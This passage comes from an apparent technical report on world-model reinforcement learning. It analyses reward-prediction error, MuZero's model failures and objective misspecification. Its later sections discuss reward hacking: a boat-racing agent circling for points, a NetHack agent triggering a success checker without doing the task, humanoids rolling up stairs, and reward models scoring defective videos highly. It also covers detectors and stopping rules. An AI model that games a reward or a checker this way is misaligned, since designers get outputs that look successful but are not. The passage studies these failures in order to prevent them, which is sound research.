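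$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|\,\Big]$$

The missing example comes from Shooter, where the game gives 20 points at the same step that the model generates its malformed explosion.

By Talvitie's Theorem 5, this sum is at least as large as the average difference between real and imagined returns over T steps. This is because a return is a sum of rewards, and two sums cannot differ by more than the total of the differences between their terms. For the planner in Talvitie's experiments, this also limits how much worse the chosen policy can be than any other. At a discount of 0.9, the shortfall is at most 40 times the difference in returns, averaged over suitable starting points, plus a term for the planner's own limitations.

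The formula has no term for dynamics error. The sum is zero whenever the predicted rewards match the real ones at every step, even if all the imagined states are wrong. Talvitie notes that dynamics unrelated to the environment might give the best reward predictions. The dynamics still matter indirectly, because no reward head can predict a varied sequence of rewards from a model that stays in one state forever.

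Theorem 6 compares the new measure with the standard decomposition, which adds the head's error on real states to a penalty for every wrong state. With rewards between 0 and M, it reads:

$$\text{hallucinated reward error}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(s_t,a_t)\big|\;+\;2M\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next state. The proof splits the paired steps by whether the imagined state is correct. When it is, the difference in reward is the reward head's ordinary error, and otherwise the difference is at most M.

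Suppose the malformed explosion is the fifth screen of a rollout and the only wrong one, with a discount of 0.9 and no penalty for shooting. The reward head is right on all real screens, so the first sum on the right-hand side is 0. The second is 2 × 20 × 0.9⁴, or about 26. The hallucinated reward error is about 13 if the head predicts 0 for the malformed screen, and 0 if it predicts 20. The right-hand side is about 26 either way, so the standard decomposition cannot distinguish a harmless wrong state from a harmful one.

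Both theorems assume deterministic dynamics and a *blind* rollout policy, which chooses actions without regard to the current state. This keeps the actions the same in both rollouts. A policy that reacted to the screen would respond to the real explosion in one rollout and the malformed one in the other, so its actions would diverge. Choosing actions at random satisfies the condition, but Dreamer's actor does not, because it takes the model state as input.

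If the environment is not deterministic, the measure can assign error to a perfect model. Suppose a coin toss gives 1 point for heads. The real and imagined coins will land differently half the time, so the hallucinated reward error is 0.5 per toss, even though the model's estimate of the return is exactly right. Talvitie argues that assuming determinism is less restrictive than it looks, because a deterministic environment that is too complex for the model, such as an Atari game, will appear random anyway.

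A model with a low average error can still mislead a planner. Jiang constructs an environment in which only the last action affects the reward, which is 1 for "left" and 0 for "right". A wrong model records every action and predicts a reward of 100 for an unbroken run of rights, but is correct about everything else. With 20 steps, random actions produce that run about once in a million attempts, so the average error under random actions is about 0.0001. A planner that searches for the best sequence will find the run, expect 100 and receive 0. One could attribute the error to the dynamics, which track a history that makes no difference in the real environment, or to the reward head, which assigns 100 to that history.

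### Three versions of Shooter

Talvitie tested two ways of training the dynamics model. DAgger-MC trains it only on real screens. Hallucinated DAgger-MC also trains it to predict the next real screen from screens it generated itself, which makes long rollouts more stable. The planner runs 50 random 20-step rollouts for each action and picks the action with the highest average return.

Talvitie used three reward functions with each method: the "perfect" one, a head trained on real screens, and a head trained on generated screens paired with real rewards. The table shows the results for Hallucinated DAgger-MC, averaged over 50 trials.

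| Version of the game | "Perfect" reward function | Head trained on real screens | Head trained on generated screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide window (7×7), no limits on the model | Slightly worse than DAgger-MC | Better than the "perfect" function | About equal to DAgger-MC |
| Moving bullseyes, whose direction the model cannot tell from one screen | Worst of the three | Better | Best |
| Narrow window (7×5), malformed explosions | Failed | Poor | About equal to planning with a perfect model |

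DAgger-MC planned about as well as a perfect model in the first version and failed in the other two. With moving bullseyes, training the reward head on generated screens was enough for even DAgger-MC to outperform a random policy.

Oddly, a learned head beat the correct rules of the game in all three versions. The rules require an exact arrangement of pixels, which a flawed rollout often misses slightly, whereas the learned head adds up evidence from many small patches and can tolerate some errors. Talvitie calls this benefit coincidental, since training on real screens does not ensure that the head will generalise well to false ones. In the third version, it did not generalise well.

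These results also make it harder to test for a faulty reward head by replacing it with the true reward function, because in Shooter that replacement makes a working agent fail. The evidence is from one small game that exposes the problem unusually clearly, and an optimal policy helped the agents explore. Still, the mechanism requires only that the model generates states outside the head's training data. Dreamer's reward head, for example, is trained on codes of real observations but applied to predicted codes in imagination. MuZero's reward loss is closer to Talvitie's method because it trains the reward output on unrolled hidden states.

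### Models that only need the right values

MuZero, with its unconstrained hidden states, takes the idea further. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of such models. It relies on the *Bellman update*, which re-estimates the value of a state by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\,\big]$$

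Here the policy π chooses the action, and $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment for a given set of policies and functions if both produce the same updates for all of them.

Only the sum has to match, so a reward-prediction error and a dynamics error can cancel. Suppose the vacuum cleaner drives through a door, receives no reward and reaches a dusty room worth 10. At a discount of 0.9, the update is 0 + 9. A model that predicts a reward of 4.5 and a half-clean room worth 5 gives 4.5 + 4.5, which is also 9. Correcting either error alone would make the value wrong. (In Atari games, MuZero's separate reward loss discourages this particular trade.)

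Errors within the dynamics can also cancel. If the door leads with equal probability to a room worth 0 or a room worth 10, a model can predict a third room worth 5 every time. The model gives zero probability to both rooms that actually occur, so its dynamics error, measured in probabilities, is as large as possible, but its expected value is exact. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can always match the expected value of the next state in this way, even in a random environment.

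Such a model is right only for the functions it was built for. If the designers begin to value the rooms differently, the third room may no longer be worth the average of the other two. Grimm and colleagues prove that fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and functions grow, and that only a perfect model qualifies once the sets include all policies and functions.

For planning, however, a model needs to be right only about functions that are the actual values of some policy. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) show that many models can meet this weaker condition for all policies at once, and that planning with any of them yields an optimal policy. They trained one such model for Four Rooms, a grid world in which the agent cannot move diagonally. In the model, the agent made many diagonal moves, but every policy had the same value as in the real grid.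 The model would have failed a test of its dynamics, even though its plans were sound.

The guarantee requires correct values for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues analysed a simplified version of MuZero's training loss and showed that, under a smoothness assumption, a low loss implies accurate values for just one policy, the agent's current one. They then added a loss for past policies, which gave a small but significant improvement across 57 Atari games.

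### Where MuZero's predictions fail

In practice, MuZero's model is inaccurate even for the current policy. He et al. trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the discounted sum of real rewards with the model's predicted sum. Their measure resembles the hallucinated reward error, but it adds up the rewards before comparing them, so a reward predicted one step late adds almost no error.

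For the policy that gathered the data, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the length of the training unrolls (ten steps in the control tasks and five in Breakout). To find out why the model was weak on unfamiliar policies, He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other two tasks. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

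They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate policies from another. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models gave very inaccurate value estimates for policies that the same agent learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model's estimate of its value is wrong. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for policies to receive different rewards.

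To see what the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates in MuZero's search with random rollouts in the model. They ran the search with and without guidance from the policy output. Unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Guided search improved on the policy output in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, guidance also kept the search on action sequences where the model's errors were smaller. So besides saving time, MuZero's policy output steers the search away from unreliable parts of the model.

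None of these tests can show which component caused the error. When the predicted rewards are wrong, the dynamics function may have produced an unsuitable hidden state, or the reward output may have made a poor prediction from a suitable one. Inspecting the hidden states does not reveal which happened, because they have no fixed meaning.

### When a perfect model gives wrong values

Values can also be wrong when the dynamics and reward predictions are both accurate. *Decision-aware* losses train a model to give accurate values instead of accurate states. One example, IterVAML (iterative value-aware model learning), trains the model so that the value of the predicted next state matches the value of the real one, and leaves the value function to a separate method. MuZero's loss is also decision-aware, but it trains the model and its values together. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues,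 2023) proves that this can produce wrong values in a stochastic environment even if the model is perfect.

The door leads to a room worth 0 or a room worth 10, with equal probability. A perfect model that samples its predictions does so independently of what really happened, so half the time it samples a different room from the one the robot entered. If it samples the room worth 0 when the robot is in the room worth 10, the loss pushes the value of the room worth 0 up towards 10. The loss on these imagined steps is lowest when both rooms are assigned 5, which is the correct average but leaves the agent unable to tell which room is better.

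The 2025 paper by Voelcker and colleagues describes a related fault in how such losses train the model. With sampled predictions, the expected loss equals the true error plus the variance of the predicted values, so training favours models that are too certain. They correct this by drawing several predictions, estimating the variance and subtracting it. Across seven difficult simulated tasks, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training for humanoids and made less difference for dogs. It fixes the model's training but cannot guarantee the right value for each state, so they recommend learning the values with a standard method.

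MuZero's usual model is deterministic and avoids this problem. But in agents that sample their predictions, the value function can be wrong even when the predicted states and rewards are right, so a return gap is not the only warning sign to check.

### Adding an observation or consistency loss

Designers can tie hidden states to the environment by adding another loss. An *observation loss* uses a decoder like Dreamer's. A *consistency loss* trains the model so that the hidden state it predicts matches the one it computes from the next real observation. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder to MuZero in five games, and also added a consistency loss in the three that were Atari games. The table compares playing strength with and without the decoder.

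| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9) | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength. When Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the two losses in Go, ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 without a clear pattern, so most of the differences in the table could be chance. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) likewise reports that an observation loss made MuZero's model more faithful but left performance about the same.

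Guei and colleagues could measure errors in observations, hidden states, policies, values and rewards separately at every step, which helps considerably with diagnosis. In Pong, the reward error rose in regular spikes because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong time. In the Atari games, decoded images stayed close to the real ones for five steps, the length of the training unrolls, and then deteriorated. In the board games, they stayed recognisable for longer.

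Decoding also revealed impossible states inside MuZero's search. In Gomoku, the search placed stones on occupied points and continued after one player had won. The decoded boards became blurry at these positions, but the values, which were the predictions that mattered, remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. This is the reverse of what happened in Shooter with the "perfect" reward function.

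The averaging in MuZero's search also helps. In Go, the mean of 15 or 30 successive estimates was much more accurate than a single estimate, because those that were too high offset those that were too low. In Pong, the errors were consistently in one direction, and averaging made no difference. Even with averaging, performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move, although larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku.

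A decoded image is not conclusive evidence, because the decoder can also be wrong. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even for hidden states computed directly from real screens. This could mean that the hidden state lacks the information or that the decoder cannot extract it. A ball missing from the decoded image after five imagined steps is therefore little evidence of dynamics error unless the decoder showed the ball at the start.

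An observation loss also has drawbacks. Guei and colleagues needed a weight of at least 25 to get good images in Breakout, and large weights sometimes caused spikes in the loss that damaged both play and decoding. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the backgrounds of control tasks with irrelevant real-world videos, Dreamer 3 focused on the background, while their agent without a reconstruction loss learned to pick out the relevant details. They still trained a decoder, but blocked its learning signal from reaching the rest of the model. Designers can inspect the output of such a decoder without affecting the agent. The decoder cannot recover information the model has discarded, although a model trained for reward may not have needed that information.

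A consistency loss avoids reconstructing pixels but can conflict with accurate values. If the next state is random, a deterministic model minimises this loss by predicting the average of the possible hidden states. Suppose the robot passes a table leg on the left or the right with equal probability, and either result is worth 10. In the average position, the robot hits the table leg, which may be worth 0. Voelcker and colleagues show that the average state is guaranteed to have the right value only if value is a linear function of the hidden state, plus a constant. The loss still helped in their experiments, where agents trained with IterVAML achieved almost nothing on the humanoid tasks without it.

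The size of a consistency loss is also hard to interpret. Jiang points out that a low loss may mean only that the encoder has discarded information, a shortcut that Dreamer's loss also has to guard against. Burchi and Timofte needed batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals across each batch of examples, to stop their model from collapsing into uninformative states. A high loss can mean that the dynamics model is poor, or that it is as good as possible in an environment that is hard to predict.

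## What happens when the given reward is itself wrong?

Fresh data, reward smoothing and consistency losses bring a world model's predictions closer to what the environment does, but they don't help when the environment gives the wrong reward. The reward head is trained to predict the given reward $R$, so a head with zero loss reproduces $R$, including any mistakes in it.

If the dynamics model is also perfect, every policy's imagined return equals the return it receives, so the policy with the highest imagined return is the best one under $R$. Any remaining regret comes from the difference between $R$ and the intended objective $R^*$. The robot that parks its dust sensor under the curtain has this problem, and more data or a larger network only makes it better at getting there.

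### Why training data cannot reveal the mistake

Two hypothetical households have identical robots, floor plans, curtains and dust sensors. In both, the robot gets a reward of 10 for sweeping the hallway and 15 for parking under the curtain. The first household wants a clean floor, so parking is worth 0 to it. The second belongs to an engineer who is testing how the sensor behaves when something covers it, so parking really is worth 15. The dynamics and the given reward are the same in both households, but the intended objectives differ.

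Let $h_t$ be everything the robot has received and done up to step $t$. The probability of a particular training history $D$ is

$$P(D)=P(o_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;P(o_{t+1},r_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

where $o$ is an observation, $a$ an action and $r$ the given reward. Here $\pi$ stands for the whole agent, including how it learns and explores. $R^*$ does not appear anywhere in the formula. Both robots start from the same observations, so they choose their first action with the same probabilities. The environment responds with the same probabilities, and both robots then face the same choice again. By induction, every history is equally likely in the two households.

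Any quantity that someone computes from the history therefore has the same distribution in both. This includes the training loss, the return gap, the disagreement of an ensemble and the trained weights themselves. An alarm that goes off 90% of the time in the first household also goes off 90% of the time in the second, where it is false. Exploring more doesn't help, because the proof works for any $\pi$. The agent can start with a belief about which household it is in, but Bayes' rule leaves the odds where they were:

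$$\frac{P(R^*_1\mid D)}{P(R^*_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid R^*_1)}{P(D\mid R^*_2)}\cdot\frac{P(R^*_1)}{P(R^*_2)}=\frac{P(R^*_1)}{P(R^*_2)}$$

A robot that parks loses 10 in the first household, and one that sweeps loses 5 in the second. Parking with a probability of one third and sweeping otherwise limits the expected loss to about 3.3 in either household, which is the lowest limit any robot can guarantee.

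Everitt and colleagues prove a general version for rewards between 0 and 1. If every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. To show this, they replace every true reward $x$ with $1-x$ and adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. Over $t$ steps, a policy's true returns in the original and altered worlds add up to $t$, so a higher return in one means an equally lower return in the other. For example, a house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower may have short-circuited its sensor, but if it bakes cakes instead, the cake reward could be the corrupt one.

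An agent can do better only under further assumptions about the reward. Designers might guarantee that the reward is correct in some states, such as the laboratory, and that only a limited number of other states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues show that even then, an agent that uses Bayes' rule to reason about corruption can have nearly the maximum regret. They reject the milder assumption that the given and true rewards differ only slightly, because known failures violate it. In one boat-racing game, an agent earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

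The proof also requires that nothing the robot receives depends on $R^*$. If the first household pulls the robot out from under the curtain, the two histories diverge. The robot would still learn only that parking ends early, unless its designers gave it an assumption linking the removal to what the household wants.

### What inverse reward design assumes

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, supply an assumption about designers. They treat the given reward as evidence of what the designers want, not as its definition. Designers have a particular training environment in mind, so they probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour there:

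$$P(R\mid R^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\tilde J_*(R)\big)$$

Here $\tilde J_*(R)$ is the expected return, under the intended objective, of the behaviour that $R$ produces in the training environment. A higher $\beta$ means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $R^*$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map contains only dirt, grass and a target, but the robot later encounters lava on a new map. Lava's reward value could not affect behaviour in training, so the robot remains uncertain about it. It plans for the worst of the reward functions that remain plausible, so it goes around the lava. It entered lava in fewer runs than a robot that took the given reward literally. Both did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

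If the designers' training house had no curtain, the robot vacuum cannot infer what parking under one is worth, and a cautious plan avoids it. If the house did have a curtain, the inference can make matters worse. Suppose the designers could choose between a reward that makes the robot park and one that makes it sweep, with $\beta$ at 0.1. By the formula, designers who want a clean floor would pick the parking reward 27% of the time, and designers who value parking would pick it 62% of the time. Given the parking reward, the robot therefore infers odds of 2.3 to 1 that its designers want it to park.

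So the method uses information from outside the training history to tell apart objectives that would be indistinguishable from that history alone. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) treats the given reward, the options the designer chose from and the behaviour each would produce as known. The method also needs a prior over intended objectives, and it cannot find the right one if the prior excludes it. Cautious planning can also miss rewards, since a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

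### Why hand-tuned rewards go wrong

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines whether designers choose rewards that work where they test them. Of the 24 experts surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

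Of the 30 reward functions, 53% failed to encode the task in at least one layout. Most participants' rewards (83%) worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave the agent 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, a step on the way to eating. The best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants ranked states by how good they were, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time.

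*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage a misspecified reward can do. An agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0 and can reach a valuable goal only through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. A full cycle takes about 102 steps, so the best policy averages 19/102, or 0.19 points per step. Suppose the designers instead give the intermediate state a reward of +1 because it leads to the goal. Staying in that state then earns 1 point per step, while the full cycle earns only 21/102, or 0.21. The agent stays there forever and averages −1 per step under the intended reward, the lowest average any policy can have.

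Tuning a reward by trial and error also fits it to the algorithm used for the tuning. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a simple learner did the real task when trained on each. The rankings at different discount factors were almost unrelated. Among 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had tried and rejected another that did clearly better with some standard algorithm. A reward that worked for one agent may therefore fail when a stronger agent, such as one with a world model, trains on it.

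### Stronger agents with lower true rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments. They trained networks of different sizes on each reward and scored the results with a true reward that the agents never received.

| Environment | Fault in the given reward | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden drop |
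|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| Epidemic policy | Ignores political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
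| Riverraid (Atari) | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Counts health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

When the reward was average speed, small networks let cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. The many cars on the main road then drove faster, so average speed rose, but the wait on the ramp made the average commute much longer. The change was sudden, so a designer watching the trend in smaller networks would have had no warning.

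Longer training and better information can also lower the true reward. In Riverraid, where the given reward undervalued smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the epidemic simulation, more frequent testing gave the agent better information about infections, but the agent earned about the same given reward and a slightly lower true reward.

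The given and true rewards were positively correlated in almost every case, including most of those where the true reward fell. An agent may still find a policy that raises the given reward and lowers the true one, even if the two are correlated across typical behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls two reward functions hackable if there are any two policies where switching from one to the other raises one reward and lowers the other.

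### Comparing a policy with one that people trust

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. People first approve a *trusted policy*, which performs acceptably but not perfectly. A detector then measures how much its action probabilities differ from those of the policy being tested in the same situations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.89, for traffic in a bottleneck. But each of the three detectors scored below 0.6 on at least one of the five tasks, and each task had only 10 to 23 policies to classify.

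The trusted policy supplies the outside evidence. In the example of the two households, the first would approve a robot that sweeps and the second would approve one that parks. A detector could then flag parking in the first household only, even though the robots have the same training history. The detector still measures difference rather than harm, since a policy may depart from the trusted one either by exploiting a fault in the reward or by doing the job better.

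### Why the true reward rises before it falls

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why this happens with agents. It describes a policy by its *occupancy measure* $\eta$, the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore defines a direction, and a policy's return is higher the farther its occupancy measure lies in that direction.

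The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction of the given reward. If that direction is less than 90° from the direction of the intended objective, the true return rises at first. When the policy reaches a side of the polytope, it has to move along that side, which can increase the given return while decreasing the true one.

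In a simplified example, a robot has three hours and three units of battery charge. Sweeping uses two units an hour, driving over a fluffy rug uses one, and standing idle uses none. The dust sensor gives 1 point an hour for either activity, but the designers value an hour of sweeping at 1 point and an hour on the rug at only 0.2. The robot starts idle, and training adds equal time to both activities until the robot spends an hour on each and the charge runs out. The given return is now 2 and the true return is 1.2. From here, the robot can increase the given return only by replacing sweeping with twice as much time on the rug. It ends up spending all three hours on the rug, which raises the given return to 3 but lowers the true return to 0.6.

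Karwowski and colleagues treat the given and intended reward functions as vectors and measure misspecification by the angle between them, after removing any part of the rewards that affects all policies equally. The angle is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies the same way, so unlike $\varepsilon_{\text{spec}}$ it is unaffected by harmless differences, such as one function doubling every reward.

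In small simulated environments with randomly generated pairs of rewards, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Designers don't pick rewards at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often their mistakes have the same effect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in much larger systems, where a high score corresponds to real quality early in training but later reflects superficial features.

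### When to stop training

The geometry leads to a rule for stopping before the true return can fall. Designers choose θ, the largest angle they think possible between the given reward and the intended objective. They stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_R(\pi_{i+1})-J_R(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR\rVert$$

The left side is the gain in given return per unit of distance the policy moves. $MR$ is the part of the given reward that distinguishes between policies. For the robot with the rug, the gain per unit of distance halves when the charge runs out. Since sin 30° is 0.5, the rule stops training there for any θ above 30°. The actual angle is 49°, so designers who allow for it keep the true return of 1.2, while those who believe it is at most 20° continue training and end with 0.6.

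Stopping can also forgo reward. If the designers valued the rug at 0.8, more training would have raised the true return from 1.8 to 2.4. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule suits tasks where a drop would be much worse than a mediocre result.

The training history does not determine the angle θ, because the robots in the two households have the same values for everything else in the formula. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward or from knowledge of how the given reward came about.

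### Evidence from world-model agents

Few published experiments seem to train Dreamer, MuZero or TD-MPC2 on a deliberately wrong reward, and the closest cases are accidental. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) trained TD-MPC2 to move a simulated humanoid with 56 joints. In tasks such as climbing stairs, the reward was proportional to forward speed and ignored how the humanoid moved. TD-MPC2 "rolled" up the stairs because this gave a higher return.

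A second agent, Puppeteer, also used TD-MPC2 but learned to imitate 836 clips of recorded human movement before training on the same speed reward. Its returns matched those of TD-MPC2 alone, but the 46 participants in a user study broadly preferred its movements. The recordings supplied information about natural movement that the speed reward lacked.

*TD-GRPC* (2025) reports a possible loophole in a task where a humanoid must walk forward among standing poles without hitting them. TD-MPC2 went to the side of the room and walked along the edge. SAC, which has no world model, did the same, so the reward is a more likely cause than an error in the model. The detour may not be a fault, since the paper describes it as a safe strategy.

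The most recent experiments, in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), optimise the world model itself. The model generates a video of a robot doing a task, a reward model scores the video, and training makes high-scoring videos more likely. The world model is therefore the policy, and the reward model's errors are errors in the given reward.

Training with two general-purpose reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, barely improved the videos. Li and colleagues found high-scoring videos with defects obscured by blur or objects, hardly any movement, simplified backgrounds or violations of physical laws. They then scored 60 clips in which the robot failed or the result was not visible, and both reward models gave every clip a positive score. Their own system lists the task's requirements, inspects individual frames and gives zero for failure.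 It gave a positive score to none of the clips with one underlying AI model and to three with another. Without the zero-for-failure rule, it gave positive scores to 48 and 51 clips, respectively.

These counts exaggerate how much the difference matters for training. The training method compares each video with others generated from the same prompt, so it still discourages a failed video that scores 0.3 if the others score 0.6. An automatic system also labeled the clips, and Li and colleagues had used the same clips to develop their method. Training with the new reward raised the task scores of three world models by 0.8 to 3.1 points out of 100. Those gains are relative to the same models before this training, so they do not isolate the benefit of a better reward.

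*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) raises the reverse case, in which a world model supplies the reward or checks the result for another agent. That agent then has an incentive to exploit whatever the world model gets wrong.

### Can a better reward head do more harm?

A more accurate reward head can make a wrong reward more harmful. Suppose the head predicts 5 for parking under the curtain instead of the 15 that the robot would receive. The robot sweeps, and the designers lose nothing. If they correct the head, the robot parks and they lose 10, because the head's error had been cancelling the error in the given reward. The general bound on the regret, $2\,(G_{\text{spec}} + G_{\text{model}})$, nevertheless falls from 50 to 30.

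Reward heads are most likely to miss rare rewards, which can include rewards from loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how an agent in the dungeon game NetHack, whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle, exploited hallucination. The program that checked for success detected the Oracle's symbol next to the agent and gave the reward, although the agent had skipped the journey. This was not a world-model agent, but in one that is, a planner can work out a whole sequence of actions leading to such a reward once the reward head has learned to predict it. If the head treated the reward as noise, the planner would not seek out the loophole.

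An inaccurate head is still a poor safeguard. Its errors are unrelated to the intended objective, so they can make the agent overlook the dirty kitchen as easily as the curtain. They may also disappear once the agent tries the curtain by chance and trains on the result. An accurate head also helps designers who inspect plans before the robot carries them out, because they can see the robot heading for the curtain in the imagined trajectory and the high predicted reward that explains it.

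The experimental evidence is indirect. Pan and colleagues varied the size of agents that had no reward head, and their test with better infection data only loosely resembles a test with a better model. Li and colleagues argue that stronger learning algorithms may exploit a bad reward more effectively, but they do not test this. A direct test would train Dreamer 3 on a faulty reward, with and without a method that improves the reward head, and score both agents by the intended objective.

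## What changes when people supply the reward?

Designers who cannot write a good reward function can ask people to judge the agent's behaviour instead, and train a network to predict those judgments. The given reward $R$ is then the label that a person gives, or would give if asked. The network, which researchers call a *reward model*, outputs the predicted reward $\hat R$. It is often separate from the world model.

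For any situation, the difference between the network's output and what people want has two parts:

$$\hat R - R^* = (\hat R - R) + (R - R^*)$$

The first bracket is the reward-prediction error. The second is the error in the label, which is objective misspecification if it changes which behaviour is best.

Suppose a person watches a clip of the robot vacuum parked under the curtain, cannot see the floor, and assumes that the robot is picking up dust. The person gives the clip 12 points, and the network predicts 14. Parking there is worth 0, so the prediction is 14 points too high. The person's mistake accounts for 12 of those points, and the network's error accounts for the other 2. If the person had given the clip 0, the network's error would account for all 14.

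Labels also differ from an environment's reward in coverage. An environment returns a reward at every step, but people label only a small sample, so the network has to generalise to the rest. But people can also label imagined states, including impossible ones for which the environment has no reward.

### ReQueST: labels for imagined behaviour

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method that uses imagined states to collect labels for dangerous situations without the agent ever having to enter them.

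1. The agent gathers experience without rewards. In the experiments it mostly acted at random.
2. A dynamics model learns from this experience, together with a model of likely starting states.
3. An optimiser constructs four imagined trajectories. One maximises disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, one maximises the predicted reward, one minimises it, and one is as different as possible from the trajectories that already have labels.
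4. The user labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the ensemble retrains on all the labels so far. Each label stands for a fixed reward. The predicted reward is the average of the three, weighted by the probabilities that the ensemble gives them.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the user is satisfied. The agent then plans with the dynamics model and the ensemble.

The trajectory with the highest predicted reward shows the user what behaviour the reward model currently rewards. If that behaviour is bad, the user's labels correct the model before the agent acts on it. Reddy and colleagues call this detecting reward hacking, though in this report's terms the hacking is mostly model exploitation, because the reward model is wrong about the label the user would give. The trajectory with the lowest predicted reward adds unsafe states that may be too rare in ordinary experience to the data.

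The main safety test was a navigation task on a square, with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner and rarely came near the trap. In the final test, it started in the upper right and had to go around the trap. ReQueST detected all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. Two baselines collected labels only on real trajectories, from either a policy that followed the current reward model or random actions. They detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

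The task suited the method. The optimiser maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a trajectory $\tau$ would be as a question and $p$ is its probability under the learned model. For navigation, Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0, so imagined positions could jump straight into the trap. They designed the task so that trajectories obeying the dynamics model would not be enough. In a car-racing game the opposite setting worked best, because people would find unrealistic images hard to label. ReQueST outperformed both baselines there too.

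In all of these experiments, the "user" was a program that read its labels from the true reward function, so the labels matched $R^*$ and the second bracket was zero. The 100% measures how well the ensemble learned from correct labels. If the program had labelled the trap as good, ReQueST could have learned those labels just as accurately, and the agent would have headed for the trap.

### Learned rewards that fail a new agent

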